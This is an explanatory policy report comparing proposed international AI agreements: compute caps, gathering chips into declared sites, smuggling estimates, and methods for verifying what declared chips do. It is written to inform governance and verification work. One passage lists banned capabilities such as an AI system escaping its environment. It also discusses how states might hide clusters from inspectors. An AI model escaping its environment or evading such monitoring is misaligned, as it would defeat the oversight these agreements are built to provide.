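Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller runs unrestricted. They deliberately set the cap below the training compute of good models from late 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes this caution to uncertainty about where danger begins. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both were close to the frontier. Algorithms will also have improved by the time any agreement takes effect, so a new model trained at the cap could be much better than one trained with the same compute today.

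When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no one had trained a system with that much compute. He intends the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He says a compute cap is unlikely to stop a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and he relies mainly on other rules for AGI. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. They would also need approval before training and, before release, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.

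Most of the thousandfold gap between MIRI and Aguirre comes from this difference in purpose. MIRI's cap has to stop progress with help only from a ban on some research, so it is set below what developers can already do. Aguirre's cap is a backstop to liability and licensing. Aguirre also counts more operations, so the gap is somewhat smaller in practice.

Miotti and Wasil also chose 10^24 FLOP, but unlike MIRI, they would ban possessing and using AI systems above the threshold as well as developing them. When they published their proposal in November 2023, GPT-4 had already been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so governments that signed would have had to withdraw it. Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using existing models.

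ControlAI's brief requires a training licence at 10^25 FLOP but gives no figure above which training is forbidden. Its absolute bans cover capabilities, such as escaping the system's environment or surpassing people in general tasks, at any level of compute.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which government AI safety institutes would choose the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Developers above the threshold would have to pass audits, and states would pause any model the institutes judged too risky. The paper's review of earlier proposals found thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, mostly lower than those in legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Biden's executive order required reports above 10^26, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have used the same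 threshold. None of these measures forbids training above its threshold, which makes setting a high one less risky.

| Proposal | Report, licence or approval | Forbidden | Who may move the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | From 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Yearly conference, later a new agency |
| ControlAI, regulator brief | Training above 10^25 FLOP; data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s | Listed capabilities, at any FLOP | The regulator's safety board |
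| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10^25 FLOP; clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s | Training above 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP/s | A new international agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Above a line still to be chosen | Whatever fails its audit | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | The parties, led by the US and China |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draft treaty | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | The agency's head for 30 days, then its council |

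The table omits Plan A because its parties keep raising their ceiling together, so the starting figure matters less than how they agree on the next one.

Few public figures are available to show how these thresholds would have affected developers in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to McCandlish, most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26, often far less.

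MIRI's cap would have blocked essentially all frontier training. Even a repeat of DeepSeek-R1 would use four times the compute it allows. ControlAI's threshold would probably have required a licence for most leading models, though "far less" than 10^26 may mean that a few were under 10^25. Aguirre's cap would have stopped almost nobody, since most of the Claude models used at most a tenth of the compute it allows. Under his liability rules, a developer could also avoid strict liability by staying under a compute line at least ten times lower than the caps. If regulators set that line at 10^26, most of this year's Claude models could be exempt, unless their distillation history pushed them over. Aguirre would need to lower his figures to achieve what he wants, and he expected that they might have to change.

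### From chips to FLOP

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much of that speed the developer manages to use:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of speed used)

Sixteen H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, together deliver 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second if the developer gets half of their capacity in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about two weeks (1.25 million seconds), and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about four years. With 100,000 chips, the 10^24 run takes under six hours.

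| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million chips (Colossus 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 weeks | 6 hours | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 years | 8 months | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4,000 years | 63 years | 8 months | 3 weeks |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, chips used only for the training run, and connections fast enough for all the chips to work on one model. With 8-bit arithmetic, the times would halve. Large clusters often run at less than half their nominal speed, which would make the times longer. The 4,000-year figure is theoretical, because 16 chips don't have enough memory to train the largest models.

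The first column shows why MIRI's numbers are consistent with each other. Scher and colleagues let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The owner of such a cluster can finish a permitted run in a couple of weeks but would need years to reach the cap, by which time the hardware would be old. The two right-hand columns show how quickly larger clusters could exceed the cap. A company with 100,000 chips could do so overnight, so the cap does little unless somebody monitors large data centers.

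Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would cover very small developers, since a single H100 at half speed passes it in 23 days. They suggest that developers above it might have to provide risk assessments and third-party audits, which would be a heavy burden for a graduate student with one chip. Aguirre's reporting thresholds for clusters and training runs match each other more closely. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP per second takes about four months at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the developers who would report training runs are mostly those who would also report clusters. ControlAI's data center threshold is much stricter than its training threshold. A site just large enough to need a licence would take more than three years at full speed to train a model that also needs one. This is presumably deliberate, since a customer could rent chips from several small sites.

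### Forbidding or licensing

An inspector needs only a count of FLOP to enforce a ban, but an official granting a licence must also decide whether a particular run is acceptable. The plans differ in how much judgment they expect from that official.

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods, for instance from a list, so inspectors would not have to predict what a model will be able to do. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

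The book's draft treaty would require more. Before starting a training run, a government would send the new International Superintelligence Agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and would give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't answer within 30 days or give notice that it needs longer, the run may go ahead. The agency can also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. A two-thirds majority of its council could allow exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. These exceptions would save useful work, but each would require the kind of judgment about danger that a ban was supposed to avoid.

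ControlAI's plan relies almost entirely on the regulator's judgment. Above 10^25 FLOP, only the regulator's decision and the list of banned capabilities limit how large a model may get. An applicant for a training licence would submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down. A second licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they added no significant capability. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue offenders criminally.

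The quality of a licence therefore depends on the tests behind it. Scholefield and colleagues, who also favor audits, quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A regulator that accepted this view could refuse every application above the threshold, which amounts to a ban, or approve runs on evidence it doesn't fully trust. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to give positive evidence of safety. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer, but this rule wouldn't improve the evidence itself.

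In a treaty between rivals, a ban is also easier for both sides to apply in the same way. American and Chinese officials could easily disagree about whether a risk plan is good enough, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Licensing makes more sense within one country, where a single regulator decides and courts can review its decisions.

### Who may move the line

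Every planner expects the caps and thresholds to change, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise their thresholds as often as every couple of months.

The book's draft treaty would let the agency's director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would have 24 hours to seek consensus and would then decide by simple majority. Its 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, none with a veto.

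That is the part I would expect Washington and Beijing to reject.

Two other proposals avoid the problem. Scher and colleagues start with a council of only the US and China and add other members later, so neither superpower could be outvoted at first. Scholefield and colleagues leave the decision to technical institutes, which may know more but answer to their own governments.

Training caps should arguably be easier to lower than to raise. If a cap is too low, people go without useful AI until the parties raise it, but if it is too high, somebody may already have trained a dangerous model, and lowering the cap will not remove it. Aguirre similarly argues that a system is extremely hard to roll back once it is in use, especially once others can match it. He would let his agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, but raise it only with something like provable guarantees of safety.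 Before an increase, Miotti and Wasil would want compelling evidence that their agency can build human-level AI safely.

ControlAI gives the decision to a board inside a national regulator. The American version of its brief proposes a panel of commissioners modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for it. This arrangement would help keep the thresholds from changing with each election, though a regulator funded by AI developers has some reason to keep them in business.

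### Whether FLOP measures danger

Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, and that capability is only a proxy for risk. Cohere, an AI developer, uses both points to argue against compute thresholds in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*.

A FLOP count is an imperfect measure of capability. Better data can make a better model with the same compute. A single total also gives reinforcement learning and pretraining equal weight. The book's draft treaty sets its post-training cap ten times lower than its main cap, which roughly amounts to weighting post-training compute ten times as heavily, but nobody has shown that ten is the right number. A distilled model can acquire much of its teacher's skill with little compute, and only a count like Aguirre's would capture this.

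The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that developers now combine several models with other software and hardware, known as scaffolding, and that a system's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses while running. Training caps don't limit scaffolding or the compute used to run a system. Carnegie adds that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, and prefers to regulate the companies that develop frontier AI. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) raises the same concern about existing laws, whose definitions may not last as new designs make training more efficient.

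Scher and colleagues accept part of this. In late 2025 they saw early signs that developers were getting more out of inference, and warned that their agreement would probably be enough if adopted soon but could become inadequate if governments delayed. A year has passed. The main protection for their cap is the ban on research into better methods, and it would have little chance of lasting without that ban.

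The usual defense of FLOP thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler use them to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and Scholefield and colleagues adopt the idea for their conditional treaty. Mistakes are tolerable in a filter because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time on an audit, and regulators can add other triggers to catch dangerous models it misses. This defense works for ControlAI's licences and the conditional treaty, but not for the caps proposed by MIRI and Aguirre, because a cap is the final decision.

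Someone defending a cap has to argue that it is far enough below the dangerous level that errors in the measure don't matter much. MIRI can make that argument for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, at least for a while. The argument is weak for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because developers can already do so much with less than a tenth of that compute.

The better defense of compute thresholds is practical. Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months for a decade. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, developers have increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen, so training has become much more expensive. Few organizations can afford a training run near the frontier, and a regulator can identify most of them.

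Once the parties agree on how to count training compute, they can compare chip numbers, running times and logs. The forum essay *Beyond the Threshold* argues that compute is measurable because a run of 10^26 FLOP either took place or did not, but this is too simple because the count depends on many choices. Alternatives to compute are harder to check. Heim and Koessler found no objective or standard way to measure the quantity and quality of training data, and they consider a model's architecture hard to quantify.

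A threshold based on capability would come closest to what people are worried about, but evaluators can't yet tell reliably when a model has crossed one. Small changes in a test's wording can change the score a good deal. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes may still be of little help to an amateur. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts with AI could get through the steps of making a bioweapon, and working backwards. Such trials take time and money, and they can't begin until the model has been trained. With a compute threshold, an inspector can stop a training run before there is a model to steal or misuse, because the developer knows in advance roughly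 how many FLOP the run will use.

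## Finding the chips and gathering them into declared sites

Inspectors can enforce a training cap only on chips they know about, so MIRI's agreement and Plan A both start by having governments find nearly all the world's AI chips. Governments would then gather the chips into declared sites, data centers that each government reports to the others and opens to their checks. Planners call this step chip consolidation, and Plan A calls the sites whitesites.

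Both plans follow roughly the same order. Governments take control of new chips at the factory, trace the chips already sold, and make owners declare what they have. They check the declarations against other records, then either move the chips or install monitoring where the chips already are.

### How small a cluster counts

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, whether or not the chips are networked. Owners would not be allowed to split up a larger stock or rotate it among sites to stay under the limit.

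The limit of 16 H100 chips is a compromise. That many chips are too slow to be an easy way past MIRI's cap, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 10,000 chips in one place are probably easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 will be hard to enforce and may still have to fall, perhaps to 8.

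The other plans set higher thresholds, about 100 H100 chips for ControlAI's data centre licence and about 1,000 for Aguirre's cluster rules, and neither depends on moving chips. ControlAI would leave the tracking to licensed operators. Aguirre would leave much of it to his remote governors, usually the chip sellers, who must stay in contact with every large cluster they supplied. Remote governance would save inspectors a lot of travel, but it needs chips that reliably stop when they don't have permission to run, and Scher and colleagues think the security features of current chips are too limited for that.

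Plan A would leave small owners alone. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says governments do not need to track down even startups' small servers.

### New chips

Any chip that leaves a factory unrecorded has to be found later. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow AI chips from the production of memory and logic parts, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared site. A factory without this monitoring would have to stop making AI chips until it was in place. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same plants by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support.

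Governments in the agreement could usually sell each other chips. The whole executive council would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, because a factory can go on making chips long after its owner has left the agreement, while a chip is useful for only a few years. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips or machines to countries outside it. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile enough for a dash to superintelligence.

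Taiwan makes most of these chips, but China would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

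Under Plan A, the US and China would tell chip companies to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. Buyers would register, accept inspections and ask permission before reselling. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway.

He also points out that the US already does part of this. In January 2026, under a policy of selling some advanced chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities as a bank would and to show that those customers do the same with their own customers. Chipmakers must also vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers. The resulting records would help with a later deal, though China would want to see them too.

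### Chips already sold

Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the world's stock. That approach would be much simpler, and production is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of the total. But 100,000 hidden H100 chips could reach MIRI's cap in about three hours, whether they were 0.5% of a stock of 20 million or 0.05% of a stock of 200 million.

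The argument is stronger for a halt than for a controlled climb. In Plan A, the declared projects keep improving, so a hidden project with a hundredth of their compute should fall further behind, at least for some years, and the size of its share matters a great deal. Under a halt, a hidden project that makes any progress gains on everyone else.

To trace chips, national authorities would first collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then compare them with what owners had declared. Foreign inspectors would see samples of the records. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs will have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Interviews with cooling technicians and data center builders could reveal undeclared sites, and police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers.

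The largest clusters come first because they are the quickest route to a forbidden model and the easiest to find. The table below follows MIRI's schedule and its ratings of what works for national authorities. The power figures assume 700 watts per H100 and exclude cooling.

| Cluster (H100e) | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | On the register by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
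| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, satellites, sales records |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, satellites, sales records |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, interviews |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 | Owners' reports, interviews, payments to owners, police stings |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments to owners, police stings |

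MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic, so these times are about half of those given earlier for 16-bit. Above 10,000 chips, a foreign government can check much of this itself by satellite. Below about 1,000, it must rely mostly on records, informants and the honesty of the other country's police.

The draft is inconsistent about the deadline for the smallest clusters. Its treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all clusters of more than 16 chips, while its appendix on the search allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. Unless negotiators adopt the longer period, many countries would probably miss the 120-day deadline and be in breach.

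MIRI expects that most chips would be on the register within days, based on a curve of cluster sizes that it fitted to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). China has about 15% of the computing performance in that dataset, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The first figure covers large clusters and the second covers chip ownership, but a gap that wide is still a reason not to treat the curve as a full count of chips.

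Each government would keep a register of the location, type and number of chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off chips they had hidden.

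Most chips would stay where they are. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could keep operating under their present owners once they had tamper-proof monitoring and adequate security. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to send their chips to a larger site but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Between those sizes, the decision to move the chips would presumably depend on whether inspectors could secure the building. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

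In Alexander's account, Plan A also ends with the US and China moving their chips to licensed data centers. Each country sends auditors to check that nobody has tampered with the other's monitoring equipment.

### What the 98.5 percent is a share of

Two figures circulate for how much of the world's compute a deal could cover. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, in Plan A's supplement on covert projects, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers. He told 80,000 Hours that this was "a bit uncertain" and that the remainder was "effectively like 1%". The similarity of the figures is not evidence for either, because one is a prediction of how many chips a search would find and the other is an estimate of where chips are before any search. Both also come from the team that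 wrote the plan.

Alexander applies the 98.5% to each country separately, so that the US could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. A global figure would be much weaker. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the world's chips and all the missed chips were China's, China could be hiding more than a quarter of its stock, based on Epoch AI's ownership figure for 2025.

In one branch of *AI 2040*, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world total in the scenario is about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project has 0.25% of the world's chips, and 5% of China's if Chinese companies still own a twentieth of the total. The project would be no more than 1.5% of China's stock only if China's share of the world's chips had more than tripled.

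### How easy the large sites are to see

The planners have good reason to be confident about finding the biggest data centers, which already draw as much power as a city. If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Epoch AI finds such sites although it cannot compel anyone to answer its questions. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that charts the data, describes the method. Researchers look for company announcements, building permits and grid connection requests, and confirm construction with satellite images. They then estimate a site's compute from its buildings, cooling equipment, substations and any chip counts its owner has disclosed. An intelligence agency could use these methods and others.

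In China, a search for chips can start with official plans. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by SCSP and the commercial intelligence firm Strider, describes a national policy, formalized in 2021, of building computing hubs in chosen regions. The eastern hubs are near the big cities, and the western ones, in places such as Guizhou, are closer to plentiful clean energy.

But Epoch AI's method depends on paperwork that a secret government project would not publish. Such a project could also hide its electricity use. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which draw as much power as a large data center, to check that none had been converted into data centers. The covert project in *AI 2040* is underneath a hydroelectric power station, so it would not need a long transmission line that a satellite could spot.

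Better chips will make clusters easier to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt was improving by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the 7 megawatts that now run 10,000 H100 chips would run the equivalent of about 43,000 after five years, so a search that relied on power use would miss larger and larger clusters.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best available test of whether governments can trace chips that someone wants to hide, and the results are poor. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in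 China.

Epoch AI's figures provide a check on the 98.5%. They imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories, or about 1.9 million including the median estimate for smuggled chips. To account for 98.5% of the larger total, a search at the end of 2025 could have missed only about 28,000. Even a search that found every legal chip would have had to find about 95% of the smuggled ones.

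Chinese officials may be able to find chips that American officials have lost track of. Many of these chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centers, where Chinese police could find them if their government wanted them to. The US would then have to trust the result. Owners would also need a reason to come forward, and because registering a smuggled chip could expose the people who supplied it, an amnesty would probably work better than a threat.

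C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade and procurement records to trace restricted chips. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They got these chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials.

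The two findings together cover about 500 chips, assuming the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid. That is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so an inspectorate would need police powers and informants as well as customs data.

Legal sales are easier to trace because each one leaves a record of the buyer. An editor's note to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a December 2025 Semafor report that the US Commerce Department would allow exports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. Such sales add to China's compute, which worries supporters of export controls.

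### Location verification

Location verification would let inspectors confirm where a chip is without visiting it. In a common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signature that no other chip can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometers. In 2026, the technology is too immature to support a deal between rivals. Scher and colleagues note that current chips would need new firmware, that owners could decline to install it, and that the chips' security probably would not withstand a determined government. They would tie the update to essential security patches, which would catch careless private owners. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress toward stronger protections built into the chips, and thought these would take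 two to five years to develop. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed chip tracking as a measure that policy specialists should pursue.

### Cases the plans leave open

Military sites are the most difficult case. Scher and colleagues would include them, but would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated monitoring there. This is probably the most that either government would accept, but each side would see least in the places where the other would be most likely to hide something.

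Cloud data centers in other countries complicate the registers. MIRI's agreement makes each government responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction, but the owner, the user and the building may be in three different countries. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their compute from cloud providers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so even a complete list of owners would not identify the chips' users. If an American company owned a data center in a country outside the agreement and rented it to a Chinese developer, Washington and Beijing could each regard it as the other's responsibility. Scher and colleagues address the reverse case, in which a customer outside the agreement rents chips inside it. Those chips would remain under monitoring, and the coalition could ban such rentals. Plan A would create more foreign sites by putting new data centers in third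 countries, so that a rival could disable them if the deal collapsed.

Nobody has estimated how much it would cost to compensate chip owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips or offer subsidized electricity to owners who move them into monitored sites. Under their proposal, governments would also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them in secret. In the US, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use.

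Compensating owners who give up their chips is manageable for small clusters, since 1,000 H100 chips cost about $30 million in 2025. It is less clear what the government would owe a company that kept its chips but could no longer train large models on them. The hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion, and xAI would surely argue that a ban on training had destroyed much of its value.

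Consumer hardware is outside both plans for now. MIRI's agreement asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone assembles a large cluster from chips bought separately. It does not require a register of every such chip, because Scher and colleagues expect few to be left over once governments have cataloged the clusters. Under Plan A, if production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments would cap it and let manufacturers trade the permits, or require new designs that cannot train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, and sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

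## Checking what declared chips are used for

With a complete register, inspectors know where each chip is but not what it is doing. A building with 100,000 H100 chips might be answering customers' questions with an approved model or training a new one that the agreement forbids, and the two look much the same from outside. The owner could show which by letting inspectors examine its code and its models' weights, but it has good reasons to refuse. A rival who copied the weights could run the model the same day without paying to train it. The code would reveal research methods, and the same machines process customers' private documents.

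Chip-use verification means finding out what declared chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets. MIRI's agreement and Plan A both require it, and it is probably the least finished part of each.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say a government has to show two things. The first is that its declared work is accurately described, meaning each model came out of the reported training and passes whatever tests the agreement requires. The second is that no other work is going on, in either known or hidden data centers. Searches for chips deal with the hidden sites, and chip-use verification has to cover the declared work and any undeclared work in known data centers. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes small labs.

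How much computing inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the cap. At half of full speed, a site with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is 0.8% of that, so inspectors who had accounted for 99% of the site's work could not rule out that the last 1% was a forbidden training run. The site could not exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in a month even if it did nothing but train. Dean and Larsen think auditors could hold the error in their reporting scheme to about 6%. That may be good enough for pacing companies, but at this site it would amount to nearly eight times MIRI's cap. A plan with a low cap needs either very exact accounts or physical limits that make large training runs impractical.

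Both plans begin by forbidding training and allowing inference, so the central question is how to tell them apart. The two differ in ways that an outsider can measure. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, and even a request of a million tokens (short pieces of text) takes up only about two megabytes. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large updates to the weights, and the finished model depends on trillions of tokens. By one estimate, reproducing a large training run takes at least a million times as much input and computing as reproducing a single answer. Researchers have proposed a test based on this gap, in which a data center's owner would have to be able to reproduce any of its outputs from approved weights, a small input and a limited amount of computing.

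Reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from inference. Most of its computing goes into the model's attempts at practice tasks, which are inference done for training. An agreement has to specify how to treat this computing.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of claims that a company might have to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that the model they serve passed particular tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. MIRI's agreement depends mainly on the first, and needs the third only for the small runs it permits under monitoring. Plan A starts with the first but will need all three, because its parties later let training resume.

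### Inspectors and limits on connections

The simplest method is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that physical inspections could begin immediately, while many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. Governments can partly make up for the missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

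An inspector who walks through a data center can count chips, check seals and cameras, and see how the machines are wired. The wiring matters because training depends on fast connections. Racks of AI chips usually have two networks. One is very fast and carries updates between racks during training, and the other carries questions to the model and its answers. Plan A proposes removing the fast network from sites that are allowed to run models but not train them, and limiting the speed of the other network.

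If a model has a trillion weights and its update takes one byte for each, the update is a terabyte. A rack on a fast network, which may carry several terabytes a second, can send that in less than a second. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours, and a training run involves a great many updates. A rack serving a chatbot probably needs only a few megabytes a second because text is so compact, so users would notice little. Inspectors can check the cables and speed limits without seeing any code or weights. Nobody has yet measured how much such limits would slow a training run at the scale of the leading companies, so planners can't say how far they could rely on the limits alone. A company that later got permission to train would have to put the cables back.

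### Recording traffic and re-running samples

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. The copy would contain everything the owner wants to hide, so most designs store only a fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can turn back into the data. Cankaya describes the procedure in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). The owner declares what its chips are doing. Taps record the time and fingerprint of each message, and sign the record so that nobody can alter it later. The owner keeps the messages themselves. Inspectors later check whether the record matches the declaration.

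To do that, they pick a few recorded jobs at random and have someone run them again. If the declared model, given the declared question, produces an answer with the recorded fingerprint, the declaration was true for that job. The inspectors need to check only a small share, because the chance that a cheat escapes notice falls quickly as the number of false entries grows:

chance of escaping = (1 − s)^n

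where s is the share of jobs that inspectors re-run and n is the number of false entries. If they re-run one job in a thousand, an owner with 1,000 false entries has a 37% chance of escaping, and one with 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. The owner doesn't know in advance which jobs the inspectors will pick.

Someone has to run the samples on hardware the inspectors trust, without letting the inspectors steal the owner's secrets. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running them in rooms with no outside connection. Powerful machines repeat the work, while separate small, simple devices compare fingerprints and control what information leaves the room. Each government has to trust only the simple devices that protect its own interests, so they don't need a chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*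 (2026) describes a similar design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that records all traffic in and out of a cluster. The owner can watch what the device sends to the inspectors by splitting the light in the optical fiber.

Re-running works as a check only if the same model gives exactly the same output each time. AI software often gives different outputs because chips may add numbers in a different order on each run. Some software keeps the order fixed, and two developers that use it in training have reported slowdowns of about 5% or less. Re-running also proves only that the declared program ran, so somebody still has to decide whether that program is training. Plan A replaces that difficult judgment with a comparison against a list of approved models and approved software for running them.

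Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle replace the sealed rooms. The owner would prove, without revealing the weights, that an approved program produced the answer. In one recent trial on very small models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. Random sampling would greatly reduce the computation, since the owner would prove only a tiny share of answers, but long inputs increase it. MIRI's working paper keeps these proofs as a second choice in case they mature.

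### Sensors, chip features and people

Other checks rely on physical measurements. A chip's power use rises and falls with its work, and training tends to keep thousands of chips busy in step for weeks. The best-known result in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, is a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using power, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were. It was tested on ordinary work by people who had no reason to hide anything. Even 95% accuracy is too low for a treaty, because a 5% error rate over thousands of jobs a day would leave inspectors with hundreds of mistakes to resolve. According to the review, power use alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

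Sensors look more useful for measuring how much computing a site has done than for identifying what the computing was for. Baker and colleagues would use them to estimate the site's total, then check whether the declared jobs, once re-run, add up to it. A power meter would show that something was missing from the declaration even if it couldn't show what.

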